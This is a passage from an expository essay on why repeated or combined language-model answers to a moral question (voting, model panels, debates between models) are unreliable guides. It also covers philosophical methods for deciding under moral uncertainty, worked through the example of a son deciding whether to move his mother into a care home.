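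Three runs help slightly in the mixed case because the easier questions gain 7.2 percentage points and the harder ones lose only 4.8. Going from three runs to five adds only 1.9 points on the easier half, which has little left to gain, and takes 3.5 from the harder half. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) classifies all the curves that such mixtures can produce and confirms that an early gain need not last. A deployer that saw the improvement at three runs and increased to 51 runs would get about 54% accuracy, well below that of a single run.

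Another way to see the problem is to ask how many independent voters the runs are worth. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their errors. It measures how tightly the share of correct votes clusters around its average. In the mixed case, γ is about 0.27, so ten runs are worth about 2.9 independent voters, and no number of runs is worth more than 3.6.

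### Two runs per question

Liu shows, in the paper on repeated inference introduced earlier, that two runs per question are enough to put limits on what voting can gain. The method needs a set of questions with known answers. Let μ be the accuracy of a single run, and ν the fraction of questions on which both runs are right. The accuracy of a three-run vote must then lie between

ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ

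In the mixed case, both runs are right on 48.5% of questions, exactly one is right on 33%, and both are wrong on 18.5%. With μ = 0.65 and ν = 0.485, the limits on the accuracy of three runs are 0.641 and 0.731. The true value is 0.662, but a deployer who knew only the results for pairs of runs could not tell whether three runs would beat one, because the accuracy of a single run, 0.65, also lies between the limits. According to Liu, a gain is certain only if questions with exactly one correct run are more than twice as common as questions with none. Here they make up 33% of questions, just short of the 37% they would need to exceed.

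The limits widen as the number of runs grows. For voting over unlimited runs in the same example, Liu's formulas allow any accuracy from 0.32 to 0.98. The long-run accuracy depends on how many questions have a chance above 0.5 of a correct answer on each run, and two runs per question give little information about that number.

Liu tried the method with three small open models on two language tasks, including judging whether a sentence answers a question. For Phi-4-mini at a high temperature, with the question reworded for every run, the lower limit on the accuracy gain from three runs was 0.72 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the measured gain was 4.65 points. Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 disagreed with itself on only about 0.6% of questions, and the upper limit on its gain was below half a point. Llama 3.1-8B became less accurate per run when Liu raised its temperature from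 0.2 to 2, but its gain from five votes rose from roughly zero to 2.57 points, because voting can correct more mistakes when they vary between runs.

#### The missing answer key

To use the method on moral advice, a deployer would need moral questions with known answers, and these are mostly clear cases. For example, *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between models, selected 100 moral cases that more than 45 people had judged and kept only those with nearly unanimous judgements. Models also do best on such cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' verdicts with people's and found that they matched less closely when people agreed less with each other.

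A test set of clear cases would therefore resemble the easier half of the mixed example. The deployer would see voting over three runs raise accuracy from 0.900 to 0.972 and would adopt it. But on the contested questions that people bring to an assistant, the same vote might lower accuracy from 0.400 to 0.352.

One of Liu's results is still useful without an answer key. A vote of three runs can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two runs disagree. When a question has two possible verdicts, anyone can count disagreements without knowing which is right. If two runs disagree on 6% of a deployer's questions, three-run voting can raise or lower accuracy by at most 3 points, and the deployer may decide voting isn't worth three times the cost. If they disagree on 33%, accuracy could rise or fall by as much as 16.5 points.

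### Agreement as a sign of correctness

The son might still hope that a verdict reached in nine runs is more likely to be right than one reached in six. Four audits published between July and September 2026 tested this idea. They used questions with known answers, mostly in science and mathematics, and none used moral questions.

In July, Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 runs per question. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. In every comparison, majorities with more agreement were more often right, but the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, an average of 89% of the largest model's runs gave the majority answer, against 82% for the middle-sized model,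 yet the largest model's majority answers were right slightly less often (48% against 52%). The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions and again found that the larger model's answers agreed more often but were no more accurate.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, put all 198 GPQA Diamond questions to two small models 64 times each. Compared with a single run, the majority vote lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger. A deployer might accept that trade-off, but a user with one question can't offset a loss on it with gains on others. Even where the runs agreed most, the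 majority was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna first attributed this to confidence that doesn't track correctness, but withdrew that explanation in a later version and left the cause open.

Many current models reason before they answer, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects a majority vote over repeated answers. The study tested each of two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, so that only the reasoning differed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the rate rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also reduced the number of mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall gain from voting changed little. Althoubi then tried giving more weight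 to answers that looked more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set did better than a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of tests.

Voting works on a mathematics problem with many possible answers largely because wrong answers are spread over many values, so the correct answer can win with well under half the votes. When the only possible moral verdicts are "permissible" and "wrong", all the mistaken runs give the same verdict, and the correct one wins only if more than half the runs give it.

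A firm but wrong consensus can arise simply because someone asks many times and the model leans towards a wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, simulated a model that has a fixed probability of giving each answer to a question and draws every answer independently. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all the agreement in runs whose majority was wrong. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on the science questions and 59% to 78% on the mathematics. The rest may be due to Ding's participants using different prompts. The mechanism isn't specific to science, but the error rates in these audits can't be carried over to moral advice.

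### A tidy average of inconsistent choices

Combining answers can also make a model's moral judgement look more orderly than it is. Wasson and colleagues, whose reversed comparisons were discussed earlier, tested whether models rank moral wrongs at all. A ranking must be transitive, so if physical cruelty is worse than unfairness and unfairness is worse than disloyalty, physical cruelty must be worse than disloyalty.

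The study took seven moral principles from a psychological theory: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. It used six one-sentence violations of each principle, sorted into six blocks from most to least severe. Each block contained one violation of each principle, which made 21 pairs. Each model chose the morally worse act in every pair, then did so again with the order of each pair reversed. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning off. Five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 sets of choices. The study excluded Claude models because they don't provide the token probabilities that the method requires.

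Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to each set:

- The weak test asks whether one ranking fits the model's more likely choice in every pair. It held in 36 of the 60 sets (60%).
- The strict test requires the model to favour that ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. It held in 8 sets (13%), six of them from GPT-5.2.
- The mixture test allows the model to use several rankings, each coherent, and to draw a different one from answer to answer. It held in 13 sets (22%).

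The mixture test matters most for repeated runs. A model might reasonably change its verdict between runs if each verdict came from a defensible moral ranking, as the verdicts of thoughtful people who disagree might. The results mostly rule out this explanation for the choices tested.

The reversals of order mentioned earlier changed the result in 26 of the 30 pairs of sets (87%), sometimes drastically. In its fourth block, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven acts. With the pairs reversed, that act fell to sixth, below a coach's wife holding a bake sale for the rival team, and eating pizza off a corpse fell from second to last. One would expect such a complete reversal if the model chose mainly by position.

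Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's twelve probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and their rankings were almost identical, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two principles at the top and bottom. But for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match any of the model's own twelve sets. Wasson and colleagues report the same for GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that its average matches two sets, the fourth block in both orders.

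They call the averaged structure illusory, which seems too strong. Suppose a model rates cruelty worse than disloyalty with probability 0.95 when cruelty comes first and 0.25 when it comes second. The average, 0.60, is a fair estimate of how the model leans once the effect of position cancels out. But each user asks in only one order, and gets either a model that almost always rates cruelty worse or one that usually rates disloyalty worse. The average describes neither case, just as the average share of 0.6 across the son's five wordings hides a range from 0.2 to 0.9.

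A simpler possible explanation for the shared ranking is that the models responded to how bad the particular acts were rather than to a general priority among principles. In every block, human raters had judged the violation of physical care to be more severe than the violation of loyalty.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Taking the majority answer to each question may produce an incoherent set of answers, even when every run is coherent. Suppose three runs agree that moving the mother is permissible only if she can't live safely at home and she would accept the move, but they disagree about whether these two conditions are met.

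| | Unsafe at home? | Would accept the move? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Permissible |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Wrong |

In each run, the verdict follows from that run's premises. But if the son takes the majority answer on each premise, he gets "yes" twice, which makes the move permissible, whereas the majority verdict is "wrong".

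The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining judgements on connected questions can meet all four of these conditions: it accepts every coherent combination of individual judgements, treats all voters alike, decides each statement in the same way from the votes on that statement, and always produces a complete and consistent set of conclusions.

Adding more runs doesn't remove the conflict between the majority's answers on the premises and its answer on the verdict. Suppose the AI accepts each of two premises in 70% of runs, independently of the other, and accepts the verdict only when it accepts both. It would then accept the verdict in only 49% of runs. Over a very large number of runs, a majority would accept each premise, but a narrow majority would reject the verdict the premises imply.

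For the son, the votes on the premises are more useful than the vote on the verdict, because the doctor can check one premise and his mother can answer the other. Voting on each premise separately also makes better use of the runs if they are usually right about each one. In the 70% example, if both premises are true, this method would give the correct verdict where voting on verdicts fails. But it only works if the runs share a rule that connects the premises to the verdict. A run might assume that the mother's safety alone could justify the move, and then counting votes on the premises can't settle the verdict.

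*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) shows how often the two approaches can differ. It used a language model to turn people's explanations on a Reddit forum about everyday conflicts into weighted logical statements, then had a program find the most consistent combination. The program's verdicts differed from the most popular ones 62% of the time, and independent human evaluators agreed with the program's verdicts 86% of the time. Because the explanations came from people, the 62% doesn't estimate how often the approaches would differ on an AI system's repeated answers. Some of the differences may also come from errors the language model made when translating the explanations.

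### Rewordings, panels and discussions

Someone who wants to combine answers can vary more than the random draw. Each way of doing so addresses a different fault.

| Method | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same text | Chance differences between runs | A leaning towards the wrong verdict, including one that the wording causes |
| Runs of several wordings, with options in both orders | Wording and order effects that pull in different directions | A bias that every wording shares |
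| A panel of different models | Faults peculiar to one model | Mistakes the models have in common |
| Discussion between models | A fact or argument that one model overlooked | Shared mistakes; it also makes the verdicts depend on each other |

Combining answers cannot supply a fact that the question leaves out. If the question doesn't say whether the son's mother can safely live alone, a hundred models' answers won't establish it, however they are combined.

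#### Several wordings

Rewording the question is the easiest way to improve on plain repetition. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three differently prompted versions of one model to classify speakers at council meetings. Separately, the versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were made by that version alone, and those are the errors a vote can correct. The vote gained only one point over the best single version because the three versions shared most of their mistakes.

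The mix of wordings also affects the result. If the son added three more versions that say "put her in a home", he could turn a majority for "permissible" into a majority for "wrong" without changing any of the facts. He should choose the wordings before he sees the answers and run each one the same number of times.

#### Panels of different models

Models from different companies make more varied mistakes than repeated runs of one model, but they still often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Of the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

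*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on short reasoning tasks about language and found that together they were worth about two independent voters. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula above. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) tested 28 models on four tasks and also reports that errors often fall on the same cases. It proposes measuring the pattern of shared errors and then setting the number of votes needed for a decision, which again requires questions with known answers.

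When a panel of models judges a moral question, the choice of models can decide the verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave three models the 1,000 most contested of 3,272 recent posts from the same Reddit forum. Before any discussion, GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in 79% to 85% of posts. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about 51% and blamed only the narrator in about a third. A panel with two models like GPT-4.1 would therefore side with users much more often than a panel with two like Gemini. Averaging numerical ratings has a similar weakness. When *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) added one source of random ratings to a group of models, the simple average became much less reliable.

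A panel is still worth consulting because, if three models from different companies disagree about the care home, the son learns that the verdict he first got depended partly on which assistant he asked.

#### Discussion between models

In a discussion, each model reads the others' verdicts and reasons and may then change its own verdict. This could help if one model has noticed something the others missed, but models may also change their verdicts simply because others disagree. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) interrupted models right after they read the other messages, before they produced any reasoning, and found that they had often already switched to the answer they would give at the end of the debate.

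Two studies show that discussion shifts moral verdicts. In the first part of their experiment, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had pairs of models answer at the same time, exchange answers and try again for up to four rounds. They instructed the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change merely to reach agreement. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash began with different verdicts on 46% of posts. Gemini revised its verdict on 41% of all posts and GPT-4.1 on 0.6%. When GPT-4.1 was paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude revised its verdict on 28% of posts and GPT-4.1 on 3%. Where discussion produced agreement, the models mostly settled on GPT-4.1's opening verdict.

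GPT-4.1 was no longer firm when the models answered in turn and later ones could see earlier verdicts from the same round. Both GPT-4.1 and Gemini then tended to follow what others had already said, and the order of answering strongly affected their verdicts. A deployer could therefore change the moral advice its system gives by changing which model answers first. These results don't show which procedure gave better verdicts, because the posts have no agreed answers.

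In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) removed differences between models by having copies of the same model talk to each other. They tested six models alone, in pairs and in threes, on standard dilemmas about harming one person to help more people. The groups talked for six rounds, and then each copy privately rated how acceptable the harmful act was on a seven-point scale. In dilemmas where the agent harms someone directly, such as by pushing them to their death, all six models rated the act as more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Overall, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas by about 80%. When the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch, discussion did not significantly change the ratings.

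Discussion among copies changed each model's leaning, and in the same direction for every model, whereas a vote only shows the leaning a model already has. Groups of people shift in a similar way, so the change isn't obviously a malfunction, but it isn't evidence that the harmful acts are more acceptable either. The dilemmas are also very different from the son's question, and nobody has shown that discussion would make models more willing to override an old woman's wishes for her safety.

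A deployer that wants models to discuss a question and also wants to count their verdicts should record each model's verdict before that model sees any of the others. Verdicts given after the discussion are no longer independent. If three models agree at that point, their agreement may be little more evidence than the verdict of the one model that persuaded the other two.

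## Choosing an action while moral opinion stays divided

Suppose the doctor tells the son that his mother's risk at home is moderate and that a family could reasonably decide either way. He adds this to his question, and the assistant's verdicts still split 6 to 4. A missing fact no longer explains the split. The care home wants an answer by the end of the month, so he has to act while the moral question is unresolved.

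Philosophers have proposed several methods for this situation, which start from a person's credences in competing moral views. The son might think the assistant has already given him these credences, 0.6 for "permissible" and 0.4 for "wrong".

### Whether a verdict share can serve as a credence

There is some case for treating a verdict's share of the system's answers as a credence in that verdict. Like credences, the shares of the two verdicts lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A language model also learns from the writing of a great many people. If its verdicts divided roughly as thoughtful people's do, the shares would estimate informed opinion, and someone with no firm view could reasonably start from them.

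A study of kidney allocation suggests that models' verdicts don't divide the way people's do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choices between two patients needing the only available kidney that people had faced in earlier experiments. In one set of 14 choices, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model went through the set 60 times at a temperature of 1. People picked the less popular patient in 17.31% of their choices. For eight models, the figure ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

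A user who treated these shares as levels of confidence would be almost certain about questions on which people disagree, sometimes in favor of the less popular answer. In several choices designed to divide opinion, most models preferred the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited.

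Dickerson and colleagues also repeated the 14 choices with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it in nearly every kind of case, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference.

The comparison is between many people and one model that answers many times, and a single person with firm views would also choose the same way each time. This is still the right comparison here, because the share of a model's answers could stand in for informed opinion only if the answers and the opinion were spread alike. The choice to flip a coin is harder to interpret. Hosseini told Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, an article for Penn State's news service, that people may choose it because they don't want to accept agency, which is different from being unsure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and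 newer ones may hesitate more.

The verdicts from the son's assistant vary more than those from these models, which were nearly unanimous, but the share of its runs that answer "permissible" is no better as a credence. A lower temperature would push that share towards 1, and nobody should become more confident in a moral view because a developer changed a setting. The runs also differ both in how they weigh safety against self-determination and in what they assume about the mother, and a credence in a moral view should reflect only the weighing.

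The son should therefore use his own credence and adjust it for the runs only as far as the earlier rules for a user allow, so a 6 to 4 split doesn't change it. He doesn't need a precise figure. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, the main book on the subject, use exact credences for convenience and believe that all their claims would also hold for imprecise ones. They leave open which credences a person ought to have.

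Suppose the son's confidence that the move is permissible started at 0.5 and rose to about 0.6 after long talks with his sister and with a nurse who knows his mother. This figure equals the assistant's verdict share by coincidence.

### The options and their scores

The facts are now settled, but the son is still unsure which of two moral views is right. On the safety view, protecting his mother from harm matters most, so he may move her. On the wishes view, she has a right to decide where she lives, and moving her would be seriously wrong. He has also learned that the home offers a six-week trial stay, after which she could return to her own house.

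He gives each option a choiceworthiness score on each view, and measures from the present arrangement, so staying at home scores 0 on both.

| Option | Safety view (credence 0.6) | Wishes view (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Move permanently | +10 | −30 |
| Trial stay | +7 | −3 |

The son could not have got these numbers from the assistant's verdicts, because "permissible" doesn't indicate whether moving is any better than staying, and "wrong" doesn't indicate how serious the wrong is. He has to judge for himself that a trial stay brings seven tenths of the benefit of a permanent move on the safety view, and is a tenth as bad as a permanent move on the wishes view.

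These comparisons within a view are easier than comparisons between views. On what MacAskill and colleagues call an interval scale, only the relative sizes of the gaps between options matter, so the son could double every score on one view, or add 100 to each, without changing what that view implies. For the same reason, he can't infer from either view that the 30 points at stake on one are worth three times the 10 points at stake on the other. The main methods differ largely in how they deal with this problem.

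### Methods that avoid comparing stakes

The simplest method is to act on the moral view one finds most credible. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) argues that a morally conscientious person chooses an option that the most credible moral theory permits. In much of this literature, a theory permits only the option it ranks highest, so under this method the son, who finds the safety view most credible, should move his mother permanently.

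The usual objection is that this ignores how much is at stake. The son is only slightly more confident in the safety view, and on the wishes view a permanent move is a grave wrong that he could avoid with little sacrifice by choosing the trial. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that nobody can say non-arbitrarily that more is at stake on one theory than on another. Gustafsson (2022) writes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that moral theories don't come with exchange rates. Without an exchange rate, the complaint that the son ignores the higher stakes has no clear meaning.

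Another objection is that the answer depends on how a person divides up the theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% split evenly among ten versions of utilitarianism, or 9% each. Egoism is her favourite theory, even when she is 90% sure that what it recommends is wrong. The son has the same problem if his 0.6 is split between a view that only his mother's safety justifies the move, at 0.35, and a view that the family's exhaustion counts too, at 0.25. The wishes view, at 0.4, becomes his favourite, and following it means keeping her at home.

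Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories count as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. The son's two safety-based views would disagree about a mother who was safe at home but wearing her family out, so they count as separate and the odd result remains. A defender of the method can accept this result. Gustafsson argues that if there is a good reason to group such views together, the method can adopt that grouping. My Favourite Option, which means choosing the option most likely to be right, avoids the problem because it adds up credence across every view that recommends the same act. Following it would also lead the son to move his mother.

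#### Borda voting

When moral views rank the options but don't specify how much better one is than another, MacAskill and colleagues treat the problem as a vote and use the Borda rule. An option's score on a view is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The person deciding multiplies each score by her credence in that view and adds up the results for each option.

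With three options, the best scores 2, the middle one 0 and the worst −2. For the son, this gives

- moving: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4
- trial stay: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0
- staying at home: 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4

So Borda voting also selects the permanent move. Its scores don't reflect that the trial stay is nearly as good as the best option on each view.

Tarsney (2019) raises two objections to the method. It seems to turn rankings back into quantities by treating every step in a ranking as equally large, and its result depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the son adds a fourth option, having his mother live in his sister's flat, and both views rank it third, just below the trial stay. The Borda scores become 0.6 for moving and 1.0 for the trial stay, so the trial stay now wins because of an added option that both views rank below it. MacAskill answers the counting problem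 by using a measure over the options, so that splitting one option into two versions doesn't give it extra weight. But the sister's flat is a different option, and the different options a person lists are often just the ones that came to mind.

#### Gustafsson's change of mind

Gustafsson rejected My Favourite Theory eight years after defending it. His argument concerns people whose moral credences are about to change, so it is relevant to anyone about to ask for advice.

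Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, A and B. She is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a bold option and a cautious one. The bold option is worth 5 according to the theory the argument supports and 1 according to the other, while the cautious option is worth 4 according to both.

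If she follows her favourite theory, she will take the bold option whichever argument she reads. Suppose that A is true. By Bayes' rule, an argument that would raise her credence in A to 0.6 then has a 0.6 chance of being the one she reads. The expected value of her plan on theory A is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always being cautious is worth 4. The calculation for B is the same, so she knows in advance that her plan is worse than the cautious one whichever theory is true. This conclusion doesn't require comparing value across theories, because each calculation uses only one theory.

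It is odd that the reading also determines which choice she faces, but Gustafsson gives a longer version without that feature. She could avoid the loss by choosing the cautious plan beforehand and keeping to it. He thinks this would mean ignoring moral evidence she has since received, which a conscientious person shouldn't do.

The same case defeats My Favourite Option and Borda voting, and Gustafsson concludes that no method can do better without comparing stakes across theories. A user who asks an assistant before every decision and acts on whichever view its answer puts slightly ahead is in similar danger of repeatedly taking large moral risks because of small changes in opinion.

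### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues defend, as their default, a method that does compare stakes. It treats moral doubt as a sensible person treats doubt about the weather or an investment, by weighing how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is

Σ C(i) × CW(i)

where C(i) is the person's credence in view i, CW(i) is the option's score on that view, and the sum runs over all the views. The son gets

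- moving: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6
- trial stay: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−3) = 3
- staying at home: 0

He should choose the trial stay, even though it isn't the best option on either view. This seems to be what a careful person would do in his place, which is the method's main attraction.

#### The exchange rate

The calculation assumes that a point on one moral view equals a point on the other. MacAskill and Ord (2019) say in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined where nobody can make such comparisons, and that people still disagree about whether anyone can.

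The son can at least find out how much his choice depends on the exchange rate between the two views. If a point on the wishes view is worth k points on the safety view, moving scores 6 − 12k and the trial stay scores 4.2 − 1.2k. The trial stay is best whenever k lies between 1/6 and 3.5, so he only needs to know that the right rate is somewhere in that range. If he thinks the wishes view deserves five times as much weight per point, because taking away someone's home is much more serious than he had assumed, he should keep her at home.

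Some philosophers set the exchange rate with a formula meant to give each view equal influence. The simplest formula rescales each view's scores so that its best and worst options differ by 1. For the son, the trial stay then scores 0.78, moving 0.60 and staying 0.40. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of the scores across views, which gives about 0.91 for the trial stay, 0.54 for moving and 0 for staying.

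The formulas agree here, but both set the stakes from the available options, and so treat every decision as equally important to every view. Gustafsson shows that both fail in his case of the woman and the two theories, where each formula shrinks the large loss and the small gain to the same size.

#### Extreme views

Expected choiceworthiness can also let a view that a person hardly believes determine the choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The first holds one person in immediate danger. The second has a 50% chance of holding four people and is otherwise empty. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian view that scores the first room −2 and the second −1, because the expected number of people saved is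 one in the first room and two in the second. It has 0.01 credence in a view based on absolute duties that scores the first room −1,000 and the second −10,000. The expected scores are −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second, so the robot enters the first room because of a view in which it has only 1% credence.

The son could face the same problem. If he gave 1% credence to a view on which any night in a care home against a parent's wishes scores −1,000, the expected score of the trial stay would fall from 3 to about −7, and he would have to keep his mother at home.

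Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a measure that extreme scores can't dominate, such as the median. They prove that choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted median is never fanatical. But if a person has only two views, each option's weighted median is its score on the view with more than half the credence. The son would again follow his favourite view and move his mother. Their other proposal, which removes a set fraction of the most extreme scores before averaging, is a compromise between the average and the median, and someone has to choose the fraction.

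Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead which suggests that no method avoids this kind of trade-off. Any method either gives too much weight to tiny credences, gives too little weight to small chances of great value, or produces circular rankings. In an ordinary family decision, the son can check whether the result depends on a single extreme score by running the calculation with and without the 1% view. If leaving it out changes his choice, he should ask whether he really has any credence in that view or merely finds it hard to rule out.

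### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) suggested another way to keep an extreme view from dominating the decision, which he offered as a metaphor rather than an exact theory. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, no matter how high the stakes are according to that view. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

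Newberry and Ord develop the idea with a voting rule called proportional chances. The delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Under ordinary majority voting, the son's 60 safety delegates could ignore the 40 wishes delegates. Under a lottery, the safety delegates have a reason to bargain, because every vote for staying at home makes that outcome more likely. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The delegates must not know this, which the son can stipulate because they are imaginary.

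If the delegates fail to agree, a lottery decides, with a 60% chance of moving and a 40% chance of staying. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on the safety view and 0.6 × (−30) = −18 on the wishes view. The trial stay is worth 7 and −3, so it is better than the lottery on both views. Moving is better than the lottery only on the safety view, and staying only on the wishes view, so the trial stay is the only option that all 100 delegates have reason to support.

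Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament finds compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose the only compromise the home offered were a much longer trial, worth +4 on the safety view and −13 on the wishes view. At every credence, either moving or staying would have a higher expected score than the trial, and no exchange rate would change that. A defender of expected choiceworthiness can reply that the trial is a poor compromise, because a lottery with a 40% chance of moving and a 60% chance of staying is worth +4 and −12, which is as good on the safety view and better on the wishes view. Newberry and Ord's objection has more force for someone who thinks that avoiding a grave wrong matters more than the scores can express.

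The main difficulty is that the parliament's rules are largely a matter of choice. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying this one may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. If the delegates vote on one choice at a time, they can't trade a concession on a minor matter for support on a vital one, and the son may make a series of choices that is worse on every view than another he could have made. If they vote on all his future choices at once, the task becomes impossibly complex. Newberry and Ord recommend the common-sense approach of using the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options.

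#### Bargaining made precise

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, put aside the voting and model only the negotiation. They use a version of the Nash solution, a standard tool in bargaining theory. It takes the outcome that would follow if talks failed, measures how much each side gains over it, and picks the agreement with the largest product of gains. In a version weighted by credence, the son would maximise

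(gain on the safety view)^0.6 × (gain on the wishes view)^0.4

If the fallback is the 60/40 lottery, the trial stay is selected again, because it gives the two sides gains of 1 and 15, while each of the other two options leaves one side worse off than it would be with no deal.

The outcome depends heavily on the fallback, however. If failed talks left the mother at home, the fallback would already be the best outcome on the wishes view. A trial would be worse on that view, so she would stay at home. The son has to decide which fallback is fair, because bargaining theory doesn't settle that. If lotteries are also allowed, the product is largest with an 80% chance of the trial stay and a 20% chance of a permanent move, but few people would choose where their mother lives by lottery.

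According to Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, the bargaining model behaves in many of the ways that supporters of a moral parliament had hoped, but so does a form of expected choiceworthiness that uses a formula to set the exchange rate between moral theories. They leave open which is better. Plant (2022) reports in *Wheeling and dealing* that their 2019 draft tentatively ranked bargaining below its leading rival, so their published view is more favourable to bargaining.

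Plant's own version gives each view control over a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. This suits decisions about money. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a banker with 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of her donations. On Plant's approach, that theory would control 60% of what she gives. A decision about moving a mother into a care home can't be divided by percentage in the same way, although a trial stay or regular respite weeks come close.

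Some evidence suggests that people find bargained compromises more natural than maximizing the sum of gains. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one example, a health proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153) and the second the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). When the sum and the product favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. But these compromises were between people, who each have a claim to fair treatment, and it is less clear that a moral view someone half believes can be treated unfairly.

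### Testing whether the instability matters

The son can now ask whether his assistant's changing verdicts make any difference to what he should do. Let c be his credence that moving is permissible. The expected choiceworthiness of the three options is then

- moving: 10c − 30(1 − c) = 40c − 30
- trial stay: 7c − 3(1 − c) = 10c − 3
- staying at home: 0

The trial stay beats staying when 10c − 3 is above 0, which means c is above 0.3. It beats moving when 10c − 3 is above 40c − 30, which means c is below 0.9. The son should therefore choose the trial stay when c is between 0.3 and 0.9.

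At his credence of 0.6, an adviser would have to be very informative to change that. With the invented likelihood ratios from earlier, a single "wrong" verdict would lower his credence to 0.43 and a single "permissible" would raise it to 0.82, both well inside the range. Only a "wrong" verdict with a likelihood ratio above 3.5 or a "permissible" one with a ratio above 6 would take him outside it. The ratio of 2 assumed for a "wrong" verdict was already generous, so he can stop asking. Even just outside the range, choosing the trial stay would be only a small mistake. At a credence of 0.25, it scores −0.5, slightly below staying at home.

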